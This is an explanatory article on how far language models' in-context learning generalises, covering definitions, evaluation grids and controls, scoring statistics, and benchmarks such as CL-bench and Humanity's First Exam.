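# Generalisation in in-context learning: testing what is learned, how it is presented and how it is used

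## In-context learning and the three ways it can generalise

In-context learning is a language model's ability to use earlier parts of its input to do better on later parts, without any change to the model itself. For example, a user can show the model a few worked cases or describe a task, and the model continues accordingly. This ability can generalise in several ways, which need different tests.

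A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights (or parameters), the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the first and largest stage of training, called pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights further, using a smaller amount of training on data chosen for a particular purpose. After training, people use the model by giving it a prompt, which is the text (or, in newer models, the text and images) that the model responds to. The prompt does not change the weights.

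Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, illustrate the best-known kind of in-context learning with a prompt this short:

```
hello->bonjour
thank you->merci
goodbye->
```

The first two lines are examples, also called demonstrations, each giving an input and its correct output. The last line is the probe, the question the model has to answer. Nothing in the prompt mentions French or translation, so the model has to work out from the two examples how the right side relates to the left, and then apply that relation to the probe.

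The name "in-context learning" comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), by Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI. At the time, getting a language model to do a task well usually meant fine-tuning it on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task. Brown and colleagues trained a very large model, GPT-3, and tested it without changing its weights. They tested it zero-shot, with only an instruction such as "Translate English to French"; one-shot, with one example added; and few-shot, with as many examples as would fit into the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could process at once, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, its accuracy was 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

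The examples behind those seven points were other trivia questions, which usually do not contain the answer to the one being asked, so GPT-3 presumably had the extra answers stored already and the examples helped to bring them out. That fits the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), which describes in-context learning as a way to "activate the knowledge learned in pre-training". But GPT-3 could also use a new word in a sentence after seeing one definition of it in the prompt, which gave it something that pretraining had not. Brown and colleagues declined to choose between these two accounts, explaining in a footnote that their terms should stay "agnostic" on whether the model learns a task from scratch or recognises a pattern from training. Later researchers call these task learning and task recognition. Usage has since drifted, and *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of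 prompting techniques, observes that practitioners often reserve the term "in-context learning" for cases where the model seems to be learning something new.

### A definition that covers more than examples

Lampinen and colleagues think that research has fixed too narrowly on prompts like the French one. Language models also adapt to instructions and to explanations of answers. They continue a series of measurements, trend and seasonal swing included, and they translate better after a line announcing a masterful translator. None of this requires matched pairs of inputs and outputs. So the authors propose a much wider definition: in-context learning is the use of earlier observations in a sequence to support later predictions or decisions, where the model has acquired that skill by training on many sequences. (Learning across many sequences how to learn within one is what the field calls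 meta-learning. Pretraining is the slow outer loop and the prompt is the fast inner one.)

They make this precise by asking when context is worth having at all. Suppose that sequences of observations o₁, o₂, and so on come from some distribution D. Let L be the loss, a number that is lower the better the prediction, and let π* be the best possible policy, meaning the best rule for turning whatever it can see into a prediction. Context matters when

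$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(\pi^{*}(o_1,\dots,o_t)\right)\right] < \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(\pi^{*}(o_t,t)\right)\right]$$

On the left the policy sees everything up to step t. On the right it sees only the current observation and the number of the step. If the average loss on the left is lower, the authors call the sequence task non-trivial, and they hold that training on such sequences will give rise to some kind of in-context learning. (The paper prints the inequality the other way round, which would suit a reward. Since its text defines a lower loss as better performance, the direction above must be the intended one.)

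The right-hand side includes the step number t to rule out sequences that can be predicted from position alone. If a sequence always runs a, b, c, d, position determines each letter, so no memory is needed to predict it. Without t, such a sequence would wrongly count as one where context helps.

A memory test is about the simplest task that qualifies as in-context learning. The model is given an item at the first step and must reproduce it after a delay. If the item is one of ten equally likely digits, a policy that can look back is always right and has a log loss of zero, while one that cannot is right one time in ten and has a log loss of at least ln 10, or about 2.3. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that calling this "learning" may seem a stretch, but they point out that a network trained to store and repeat lists of continuous numbers can do so for lists that never occurred in its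 training.

On the broad definition, much ordinary reading also counts as in-context learning. When a trophy does not fit into a suitcase because "it" is too big, the reader needs the earlier words to know that "it" is the trophy. An earlier mention of a river or a cashier likewise tells the reader which meaning of "bank" is intended. These are simpler cases than the French prompt, and the authors suspect that the skill needed for that prompt grows partly out of the skill used in ordinary reading. *Nested Learning* (2025) also defines in-context learning broadly, as a model's ability to adapt to and learn from a given context, whatever the model's architecture.

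The definition is so broad that two models can both "do in-context learning" and differ in nearly everything an evaluator cares about. The inequality concerns the best possible policy, and an actual model may fall well short of it. An n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few words before it, adapts to context in a rudimentary way but does not generalise in any interesting way. Lampinen and colleagues therefore turn from the definition to how far the learning generalises.

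### What is learned, how it is presented, how it is applied

They divide that question along three axes. One is what the model learns, which covers whether it can learn a new task or only recover tasks from its training, and how the answer changes as the new task gets further from the training data. Theorists have done a fair amount of work on this, for instance by training models to fit functions from examples and then testing them on functions drawn from a different distribution.

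Another axis is presentation, the form in which the prompt conveys the task. The French prompt could convey its rule through pairs of phrases, an instruction, an explanation or, for a multimodal model (one that accepts images as well as text), a picture. Researchers have measured how much reordering or reformatting the examples changes accuracy. They know less about how the forms interact. For example, Lampinen and colleagues say more work is needed on whether a model learns a new task from examples more easily if its training included instructions for related tasks.

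The remaining axis, application, is how a probe requires the model to use what it has learned. A model that has inferred a function from whole numbers might have to apply it to fractions, or by analogy to letters or the stops on a subway line. It might also have to run the function backwards, write code for it, or explain in words what the function does.

A 2021 experiment by Hill and colleagues, which the paper uses as a case study, illustrates the division. A simulated agent walks around a room and hears a made-up name at each object. Then, in a second room with the objects shuffled, it has to go to the one that is named. The names are random and change in every episode, so what the agent learns is always new. Lampinen and colleagues suggest changing the presentation but not the content by telling the agent in words that "a book is a dax", hanging a labelled map on the wall, or letting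 it hear only which names an object does not have. Hill and colleagues themselves varied the application by asking the agent to put the named object on a bed or a tray.

The authors call the axes only "partly-distinct" and say they "cannot be entirely disentangled". One reason, drawn from their remarks on flexible use, is that an evaluator generally has to write an instruction to request a new use of a rule. So even if the model learned the rule purely from examples, a test of whether it can apply the rule also tests whether it can combine those examples with an instruction, and a wrong answer could come from a failure at either. The authors still keep the division because each axis suits a different kind of evaluation.

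### One function, from numbers to presidents

Lampinen and colleagues use a conversation with Gemini Pro, a Google model, to illustrate flexible application. The user gave three examples of a function f, f(24) = 25, f(3) = 4 and f(176) = 177, and asked for f("c"). The model replied that f seems to add 1 to its input, so f("c") would likely be "d". All the examples used whole numbers, so asking about a letter tests application in a new domain. The model also stated the rule, which is another kind of application, although the user hadn't asked for it.

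Next the user supposed that f(X) = "p" and asked for X. Finding the answer, "o", requires inverting the rule, which is again a matter of application. Then the user asked what f(South Kensington) is when going east on the London Underground's District Line. The model took f to mean the next station eastbound and correctly answered Sloane Square. The domain is new once more, and this time applying the rule also requires knowledge of the Underground map, which is not in the prompt and has to come from pretraining.

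The fourth question introduced a second function, g(X) = f(f(X)), and asked for g(Liverpool Street) going west on the Central Line. This tests whether the model can compose the rule with itself. It also touches on presentation, because g was defined by a formula and f by examples. The model answered incorrectly, naming Bethnal Green as the next station westbound, although it lies to the east, and did not name a second station. After a hint to think about directions, it gave Bank and then St Paul's, which is correct.

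The model had correctly described f as the next station westbound and g as two such steps, but it got the geography wrong. Scoring the answer simply as a failure would hide this distinction. A wrong answer to an application probe may reflect a missing fact about the new domain rather than a rule the model never learned, and the evaluator needs some way to tell the two apart. The corrected answer is also not quite comparable with the others, because the model gave it after a hint.

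Finally, the user asked for g(Richard Nixon) without saying what f should mean for people. The model suggested that f might give the next president, so applying it once gives Gerald Ford and applying it twice gives Jimmy Carter. This combines a new domain with the composition from the previous question, and the model had to find the analogy itself. Three sums about whole numbers do not determine what f does to a president, so the answer is right only in the sense that most people would find the same analogy natural.

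All five questions therefore test application, and the conversation provides little evidence about the other two axes. Nobody presented "add one" in another form to see whether the answers would change. The conversation also doesn't show the model learning anything new. The paper warns that the successor function is "an extremely common function" and that the exchange only illustrates the idea of flexible reuse. The user also never asked a plain question such as f(50), which would have tested the model on inputs like the examples.

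### Whether it is learning at all

Lampinen and colleagues raise the objection that "learning" may have lost its meaning if resolving a pronoun counts as in-context learning, and they say they have some sympathy with it. They reply with a case they expect most readers to accept, in which a model meets a truly novel definition in its prompt and uses it to answer later questions correctly. Such a model has surely learned something, and they argue that it is a small step from there to a model that keeps track of who owns which pet in a passage about people it has never encountered. The reply works for these cases, but it depends on the material being new to the model, a condition that the inequality does not contain. It therefore relies on the first of the three axes to justify the word "learning", and it does not cover prompts that only remind the model of what it already knows.

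Another objection is that in-context learning leaves the model's weights unchanged. In a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the host Sonya Huang suggested that today's assistants do some in-context learning. Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn from reward by trial and error), answered, "Their weights never change." Javed, a former student of Sutton's, accepted that context changes the model's state and therefore its next prediction, but maintained that the model itself has stopped learning. In an earlier conversation with Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton had complained that language models do not adjust when something unexpected happens. Patel replied that they do adjust within the context, giving the example of a model that is working on a maths problem, notices that its approach is wrong and starts again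 with another.

A mathematical result complicates the distinction Sutton draws. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, studied the transformer block, the repeating unit of most language models, in which an attention layer gathers information from the context and passes it to a second layer with its own weights. They proved that running the block with a context gives the same output as running it without the context but with a small, specific change to the second layer's weights. In this sense the prompt acts as a weight update, but the update isn't stored and lasts only as long as the context does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes "long-term memory loss", meaning that whatever one call to the model should pass on to the next has to go back into the prompt. So Sutton is right if learning means lasting change, despite the equivalence. But in-context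 learning does count as learning in the sense that matters for testing how far it generalises, which is doing better because of what one has just seen.

Some researchers accept the term "learning" but doubt how far in-context learning generalises. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, concluded from a theoretical model that in-context learning is "more about identifying the task than about learning it". Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, say that most existing theory still describes it this way, and they try to extend the theory to tasks that are absent from pretraining but break down into familiar subtasks. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning, but reports large-scale experiments in which models had limited success with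 unseen tasks. The models picked up regularities in the prompt, which left them sensitive to shifts in the data.

*CL-bench* (2026) uses a separate term, "context learning", for acquiring new knowledge from a prompt, and reserves "in-context learning" for following the pattern of examples. Its tasks include entirely fictional legal systems, which a model cannot remember from training. The best model at the time solved only 23.7% of the tasks, but each solved task with a fictional legal system is very close to the case Lampinen and colleagues rely on to defend the word "learning".

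## Setting up the comparison and scoring it

A single score rarely shows how far a model's in-context learning generalises. The best model on CL-bench failed about three quarters of the tasks, and each failure has at least two possible causes. The model may not have learned the new material from the prompt, or it may have learned it but misapplied it. Distinguishing these causes requires comparing scores from two conditions that differ in only one respect.

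The three axes form a grid of conditions. Each cell combines one content (the rule or facts that the model has to learn), one presentation and one application. Saying that a model generalises in context then means that its accuracy is about the same in two cells that differ on only one axis. If the cells differ on two axes, a drop in accuracy could come from either difference or from both together.

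### Filling the grid with a room of objects

Hill and colleagues' room experiment is a good first example because its content is simply which name goes with which object. The presentation is the name that the agent hears at each object, and the basic application is going to the named object in the second room. In *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow* (2020), they report that the agent learns the names of entirely unfamiliar objects from one exposure to each. Psychologists call this fast-mapping when children do it.

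Changing how the agent learns the names gives the rows of a small grid, and changing what it has to do with them gives the columns:

| How the agent learns the names | "Go to the dax" | "Put the dax on the bed" |
|---|---|---|
| Hears each name at its object | Tested | Tested |
| Gets sentences such as "a book is a dax" | Proposed | Empty |
| Hears which names an object does not have | Proposed | Empty |
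| Sees a labelled map on the wall | Proposed | Empty |

Hill and colleagues ran the experiments in the top row, and Lampinen and colleagues proposed the others without running them. Moving down a column should change only the presentation. However, a sentence like "a book is a dax" works only for an object that already has an ordinary name, and the original objects were unfamiliar. An experimenter who swaps in books for the sentence row therefore changes the content too, so a fair comparison would use books in both rows.

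Negation can give the agent less information than hearing the names outright. Suppose the room holds three objects named dax, blicket and wug. An agent that hears "this is neither a dax nor a blicket" can work out that the object is the wug, and one such sentence per object settles all the names. If there were a fourth name, the same sentences could leave the answer open. Even with three names, the agent has to reason by exclusion, a step it doesn't need when it hears the name directly. The map also adds a step, since the agent has to match places on the map to places in the first room before the objects move. A lower score in the negation or map row could therefore come from the added step rather than from trouble learning words.

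Moving across a row can also make failures hard to interpret. "Put the dax on the bed" combines a word the agent has just learned with words such as "put" and "bed", which it learned slowly during training. If the agent fails, the experimenter needs to check whether it can put anything on a bed, by asking it to do the same with an object whose name it learned in training.

Another proposed probe is "find the daxet", where "daxet" blends two new words. The agent learns that "dax" means red and "blicket" means cube, and has to infer that a daxet is a red cube. This probe doesn't fit the existing grid as another column, because the content has also changed: the names now stand for a colour and a shape instead of whole objects. The agent should be compared with one that learned the same two words and has to find something red, or a cube.

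Even the basic task differs from the examples. In the first room the agent sees an object and learns its name, while in the second it is given a name and must find the object, so "go to the dax" already reverses what it learned. The room and the positions have also changed. The experimenter should therefore decide which probes count as "like the examples" before running anything.

### Two controls and two gaps

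Two controls make the cells of the grid interpretable. The first is the no-context baseline, which is accuracy on the same probes when the prompt leaves out the material the model is supposed to learn. In the room example, the agent goes straight to the second room. Because the names are random, it can only guess, and with three objects it would be right a third of the time. A baseline well above guessing means that the model already knew the answers or could infer them from the probes.

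The baseline is harder to build when learning and testing overlap. Lampinen and colleagues imagine a series of rooms in which the agent meets some new names and has to use some old ones. To build the baseline, the experimenter would have to remove every earlier room in which the tested name occurred and leave the rest of the agent's experience unchanged.

In the stated-rule control, the prompt states the rule or structure that the model otherwise has to infer. This adds little to the basic room task, where the agent hears each name directly and has no rule to infer. For the daxet, the prompt could state that a blend of two names means a thing with both properties. If the agent still fails, it has some difficulty beyond inferring the rule.

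Write A(p, u) for accuracy with presentation p and use u, with the content fixed. The two gaps are then

$$\text{presentation gap} = A(p_1,u)-A(p_2,u)$$

$$\text{application gap} = A(p,\text{familiar})-A(p,\text{new})$$

Here, familiar probes resemble the examples, and new probes require a new use of the same rule. The presentation gap compares two presentations on identical probes, so probe difficulty largely cancels out. The application gap compares familiar probes with new ones, which may be harder. For example, a raw application gap would count Gemini's mistake on the Central Line as a failure to carry the rule over, even though the model had the rule right.

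The stated-rule control estimates how much harder the new probes are for a model that has the rule. Subtracting its application gap from the gap found with examples leaves the loss specific to transferring a rule learned from examples.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model has to learn a made-up rule for reordering a list. The examples use letters. There are 200 familiar probes, which also use letters, and 200 new probes, which use names of cities. The model answers every probe twice, in separate conversations, once after seeing examples and once after reading the rule. Its accuracy is:

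| | Familiar probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|
| After examples | 90% | 52% |
| After the stated rule | 96% | 88% |

The raw application gap after examples is 90 − 52 = 38 points. But the model also loses 8 points on the new probes when it has the rule in front of it, so some of the 38 points reflects how hard it is to reorder city names. The loss special to carrying the rule over is

$$(88-52)-(96-90)=30\text{ points}$$

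which is the same as 38 − 8.

The 30-point difference depends on measuring in percentage points. Stating the rule cuts the error rate by 60% on familiar probes (from 10% to 4%) and by 75% on new ones (from 48% to 12%), so the two kinds of probe look much more alike when measured by the share of errors removed. In terms of odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, stating the rule multiplies the odds by 2.7 on familiar probes and by 6.8 on new ones. Stating the rule helps more on new probes on all three scales, but the scales can disagree when scores are close to 0% or 100%, so the evaluator should choose one in advance.

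We also cannot tell from the subtraction why the loss occurs. The model may have inferred the right rule and failed to apply it to cities, or it may have inferred a narrower rule that works for letters but fails elsewhere.

How much of this could be chance? With n independent probes and accuracy p, the standard error of the accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.52\times0.48}{200}}\approx0.035$$

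or about 3.5 points. Roughly, if the evaluator drew fresh sets of 200 probes again and again, the scores would typically differ from the true value by that much. The usual 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives 45% to 59%.

Comparing the 52% with the 88% calls for a different calculation, because both scores come from the same 200 probes. McNemar's test uses this pairing. In the example, the model answers 98 of the new probes correctly in both conditions and 18 incorrectly in both. These 116 probes provide no evidence about which condition is better. The other 84 are discordant: the model gets 78 right only after the stated rule and 6 right only after the examples. If the two conditions were equally good, the 84 should split about evenly. The test statistic is

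$$\frac{(78-6)^2}{78+6}=\frac{5184}{84}\approx61.7$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and the probability of getting 61.7 or more by chance is far below one in a trillion.

McNemar's test shows that stating the rule helps on the new probes. It does not test the 30 points, which also depend on the familiar probes. For that the evaluator needs the standard error of each paired difference. If b and c are the two discordant counts, it is

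$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The standard error for the new probes is 3.8 points. If the discordant counts on the familiar probes are 15 and 3, which fits the 6-point difference there, the standard error for those probes is 2.1 points. If the two sets of probes are independent, the standard errors combine as √(3.8² + 2.1²) ≈ 4.3, so the 95% interval around the 30 points runs from about 21 to 39.

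All these calculations assume that the probes are independent, which is often false. Two hundred probes of one rule with one set of examples support a conclusion only about that rule and that set. Another rule or set of examples might give a different result, so an evaluator who wants to generalise needs several of each and should treat the rule, not the probe, as the unit of sampling. The number of comparisons matters too. A grid with five presentations and four applications has 20 cells, and comparing every cell with every other will turn up some significant differences by chance.

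### Repeated tries and close variants

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can get a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. A single run therefore can't show whether the 52% in the example comes from a model that gets the same 104 of the 200 probes right every time or from one that has a 52% chance of getting each probe right.

Pass@k and passᵏ can distinguish a model that always gets the same 52% of questions right from one that has a 52% chance of being right on each try at any question. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries is right, and passᵏ is the chance that all k are right. For the first model, both scores stay at 52% whatever k is. For the second, pass@4 is 1 − 0.48⁴, or about 95%, while pass⁴ is 0.52⁴, or about 7%.

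Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) make the most thorough recent use of these scores in *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 elementary questions from Google. They argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide how often it fails at easy things, so they group the questions into 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). In one family, the model sees a picture of a neon sign and has to list the colour of each word's third letter.

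The strictest score is family pass⁴, which gives a model credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four tries, 16 answers in all. Kelly and colleagues sampled six answers to each question. The usual estimate of pass⁴ for a question is then the share of all possible sets of four answers that contain no error, so one wrong answer in six lowers the estimate from 1 to 1/3.

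The top five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and solved every family under the lenient score, which requires only one success in four tries. On the strict score, family pass⁴, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the strict score was 7.6 to 80.1 points lower than the lenient one.

A strict score is bound to be lower than a lenient one, so the drop should be compared with what random errors would produce. Faisal reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scores 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on family pass⁴. If its errors were scattered at random, it would get all 16 answers in a family right with probability 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%. The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster in a minority of hard families. The model's failures on those families are more than bad luck on a single try, although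 it can still solve them sometimes.

Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that error rates this small can compound until a model fails most multi-step tasks. A model that is 97% accurate per step would fail more than half of its tasks once they reached 23 steps, assuming errors are independent. These results contradict that assumption for repeated tries at related questions. If errors cluster, a model would fail some long tasks nearly always and others hardly ever.

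Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if the failure would look absurd to a person, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail at easy questions in general. The scores also don't show that people are more reliable than models. According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at the seed questions, which is below the best models' single-try scores on the full set. Nobody appears to have measured the raters' consistency over 16 answers.

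Humanity's First Exam also tests very little in-context learning. Most of its questions draw on skills that models already have, such as counting and reading. Eight families require the model to manipulate symbols strictly by a rule. Analogical reasoning, the category closest to applying a rule in a new domain, has no families in the final set. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning helped far less there than on text. If an experiment presents a rule as an image, many errors could likewise come from misreading the image. An evaluator can check this by giving the model the extracted text instead.

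The design still carries over well. In the invented example, the evaluator could arrange the 200 new probes as 50 families of four, with the probes in each family sharing a rule and a kind of application. Six tries at each probe, for both kinds of probe and both presentations, would take 4,800 answers. The uncertainty should then be calculated from 50 families, not 200 separate probes. Kelly and colleagues do this with what Rojas describes as a family-clustered bootstrap. They redraw the families at random 10,000 times, recompute the score each time, and use the spread of the results as the margin of error.

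Strict scoring can inflate small gaps, so it should accompany single-try accuracy rather than replace it. If errors were independent, the 96% and 90% on familiar probes would become 52% and 19% with all 16 answers required to be correct, and a 6-point presentation gap would grow to 33 points with no change in the model. The stated-rule control needs the same strict scoring as the examples for the comparison to be valid.

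### Grading the probes by distance

Dividing probes into familiar and new is crude, since a new use can be slightly new or very new. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, use five levels of distance instead. They start from 64 competitive-programming problems, each with a solution in Python, and test how far each one helps with other problems. In the in-context condition, the prompt contains the matching original problem as an example. The model is Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, meaning one that writes out intermediate steps before answering. Its pass rates were:

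| Level | What the model has to solve | No example | Matching example |
|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | The original problem | 26% | 65% |
| D1 | The original problem, but in C++ | 24% | 57% |
| D2 | The same computation behind a new story | 29% | 63% |
| D3 | A different problem of the same algorithmic type | 24% | 17% |
| D4 | A problem chosen without regard to the original | 22% | 10% |

The example helped the model up to and including D2, where the story had changed but the old solution still worked. At D3, where the model needed a new solution of the same general type, it did worse with the example than without one. So the model could reuse a solution when the story changed but could not draw a broader lesson from it. A randomly chosen example also lowered the pass rate on the original problems, to 21%, which shows that the benefit came from the match and not from having an example in the prompt.

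Zhang and colleagues turn such results into a measure by subtracting the pass rate without an example, which serves as the no-context baseline. They then divide by the room left for improvement. If rᵢ is the pass rate at level i after learning and bᵢ the rate before, the normalised gain is

$$G_i=\frac{r_i-b_i}{1-b_i}$$

and the near-far gap is the average gain at D1 and D2 minus the average gain at D3 and D4:

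$$\frac{G_1+G_2}{2}-\frac{G_3+G_4}{2}$$

For the matching example this comes to 57.9 points.

The gains at each level are a usable measure of application, but the near-far gap summarises them poorly. Random examples lowered the pass rate at both near and far levels, yet their near-far gap is only 1.1 points, which would suggest excellent transfer. Dividing by the room for improvement also makes little sense when the pass rate falls. At D4, the matching example reduced the pass rate from 22% to 10%, a loss of more than half the model's correct answers, but the formula gives −15.4%.

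The main comparison also lacks a stated-rule control, so it doesn't show how well the model would do if the prompt described the right method. Zhang and colleagues did add abstractions and hints to the examples, and found that these helped mainly at the near levels. The average difficulty rating of the problems rises from 1706 at D0 to 1905 at D3 and 2076 at D4, but the model's pass rates without an example are fairly level, which suggests that the higher ratings make little difference to its unaided performance. Each level has only 64 problems, so the standard error of a 60% pass rate can be as large as 6 points, and the difference between D1 and D2 means little.

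Their most useful idea for an evaluator may be what they call matched memorisation. To compare training methods, they pick versions of the model that do equally well on the original problems, then compare those versions on the more distant ones. At a pass rate of about 70% on the originals, a model fine-tuned on the reference solutions solved 29% of the problems at D2, no better than before training, while one trained by reinforcement learning solved 43%. They could not match in-context learning this way, because it has no training run to stop partway. An evaluator could still come close by adding examples to the prompt until accuracy on familiar probes equals that of the stated-rule control. Any difference on the new probes would then not come from the head start that the stated rule had in the invented example.

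### What each pattern of results implies

| Pattern | What it implies |
|---|---|
| High no-context baseline | The probes are a poor test of learning from the prompt |
| Low accuracy even with the rule stated | The probes are too hard in themselves to show whether learning failed |
| On familiar probes, low after examples but high with the rule stated | The model can use the rule but does not infer it from the examples |
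| After examples, high on familiar probes but low on new ones; high on both with the rule stated | What the model learned from the examples does not carry over |
| High on single tries, low across repeated tries and variants | The model can apply the rule, but not reliably |
| Low no-context baseline, and high accuracy after examples on both kinds of probe, across tries and variants | The model learned the rule from the prompt and can carry it over to the uses tested |

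## Building a task the model does not already know

These comparisons all assume that the model did not know the rule before it read the prompt. An evaluator cannot be sure of this, because pretraining covers much of what people have written and the developers of leading models rarely publish their training data. A rule that seems original to the person who wrote it may be a standard puzzle under another name. If the model already knows the rule, the examples only have to cue it, and the model may succeed on a supposedly new use only because training included that use too.

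### Recognising a task and learning one

Most prompts allow both task recognition, where the model picks out a task it knows from training, and task learning, where it acquires a new rule. Suppose the examples are film reviews, each with the label "positive" or "negative". A model could learn from them which reviews go with which label. It could also just notice that this is sentiment classification, and then judge the next review as it would have anyway. Changing the labels separates the two:

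| Labels in the examples | A model that only recognises the task | A model that only learns from the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accurate | Accurate |
| Random | Still accurate | At chance |
| Flipped, so that good reviews are "negative" | Gives the ordinary labels | Gives the flipped labels |
| Arbitrary symbols, such as "foo" and "bar" | At chance | Accurate |

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones. This barely reduced accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks in twelve models, including GPT-3. Accuracy depended more on whether the examples showed the possible labels, what the inputs looked like and how to lay out an answer. The models of the time therefore seemed mostly to recognise tasks they already knew.

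*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) found that whether a model follows the labels in its examples depends on its size. When the labels were flipped, small models largely ignored the change and kept giving the ordinary labels. The largest models gave the flipped labels often enough to score below chance against the ordinary ones, and they also did better than small models when arbitrary symbols replaced the labels. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan et al., 2023) compared correct, random and arbitrary labels and reached a similar conclusion. The ability to recognise a familiar task changed little with model size or the number of examples, while the ability to learn a new mapping from inputs to labels improved with both.

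These experiments isolate task learning, but they leave very little to learn. There are only two ways to assign "foo" and "bar" to good and bad reviews, so a model that already distinguishes the reviews by sentiment needs only one clear example to work out which label is which. Tasks with much more new material provide better evidence for later models. On CL-bench, GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of tasks with the context and 0.9% without it, so at least some of what it needed must have come from the prompt.

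### Where new content can come from

The surest way to get new content is to invent it. For CL-bench, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write a legal system for a fictional country and design a programming language with its own syntax. The answers can't appear in training text until someone publishes the test. But people base their inventions on what they already know. A made-up criminal code probably punishes murder more severely than theft, and a model can guess that without reading it. The invented rules therefore need to differ from what a sensible reader would expect, and the probes need to have answers that depend on those differences.

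Altering something real makes this easier to control. The experts also changed historical events, scientific definitions and technical specifications, so the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. Errors are then informative, because a model that falls back on memory will give the original answer rather than an arbitrary wrong one. The weakness is that a question tests the change only if the change affects its answer. If a chess variant lets bishops jump over other pieces, a question about a bishop on an open diagonal has the same answer as in ordinary chess, and only questions with a piece in the way test the new rule. A model may also reject the altered fact as a mistake in the prompt, which is a different failure from not having learned it.

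Very recent or obscure material, such as a new product manual or the grammar of a little-documented human language, is realistic, but its novelty is the hardest to defend. Whether material is recent enough depends on when a particular model's training data ends, and obscure material may still be in that data. For example, one of Dou and colleagues' sample criteria requires the answer to state the production budget of *Star Wars: The Force Awakens* as given in the prompt's source, but a model could easily have seen that figure in training.

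Arbitrary symbols, like the random names in Hill and colleagues' room of objects, are easy to generate. The experimenter can draw new ones for every trial, so publishing the test does not compromise it, and the chance score is known in advance. However, the symbols can still carry associations from training. "Dax" and "blicket" are stock words in experiments on how children learn language, so a model may well expect them to name objects. Redrawing the pairings for each trial spreads the effect of such expectations evenly, but the task's underlying structure may still be entirely familiar even when every name is new.

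The no-context baseline detects all of these leaks to some degree, but only if the experimenter removes the material to be learned and keeps the instructions about how to answer. Without those instructions, the model may fail because it doesn't know the required format, which would make the baseline misleadingly low. A low average can also hide a few probes that the model gets right every time, so it helps to check each probe separately over repeated tries.

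Each new model needs its own baseline. Dou and colleagues finished their data after the release of HY 2.0, the Tencent model among the ten they tested, which rules out leakage into that model but not into later ones. The *CL-bench* repository links to a public dataset that includes both the tasks and the grading criteria. Tencent, which built the benchmark with Fudan University, lists better context learning among the improvements in its April 2026 model, Hy3 preview. That improvement may be genuine, but a higher score on these tasks cannot establish it without a new baseline. An experimenter can be certain what is new to a model only if the model was trained from scratch on known data.

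### CL-bench: new material written by experts

The highest recent score is 28.1%, reported in July 2026 by Zhong, Li and colleagues in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*. They had GPT-5.1 list the requirements in the context before answering, then check and repair its draft against the list. The *CL-bench* page of the tracking site LLM Stats gives 20.5% for a newer model, MiniMax M3, without this procedure. In the original tests, from February 2026, ten models averaged 17.2%, and GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%. *Context-CoT* (2026) reports 9.1% for the small model Qwen3.5-4B, and 12.9% after fine-tuning on reasoning that works from the supplied context. Models have improved quickly since these tests, so the scores are more useful for understanding the benchmark than for judging current models.

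CL-bench has 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks. The contexts average about 10,400 tokens and the longest has 65,000. Writing one, with its tasks and grading criteria, took about 20 hours of expert work. The tasks fall into four categories:

| Category | Example of what the context contains | Tasks | Average of ten models | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge reasoning | A fictional legal system | 663 | 17.9% | 25.3% |
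| Rule system application | The rules of a new game | 566 | 17.3% | 23.7% |
| Procedural task execution | A product manual | 471 | 18.5% | 23.8% |
| Empirical discovery and simulation | Data from an experiment | 199 | 11.8% | 18.1% |

The experts wrote 31,607 yes-or-no criteria for grading the answers, about 17 per task. GPT-5.1 grades the final answer without access to the reasoning before it. The tested model gets credit for a task only if its answer meets every criterion.

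In one task, the context documents a made-up drone delivery system, and the user wants an urgent delivery of hazardous material, using a function called `force_launch_override()` to skip the safety checks. The function does not exist, and Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use it. The task also required a safe alternative, but the model's version left out the required request for airspace clearance and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. The response met two of the four criteria and so scored zero.

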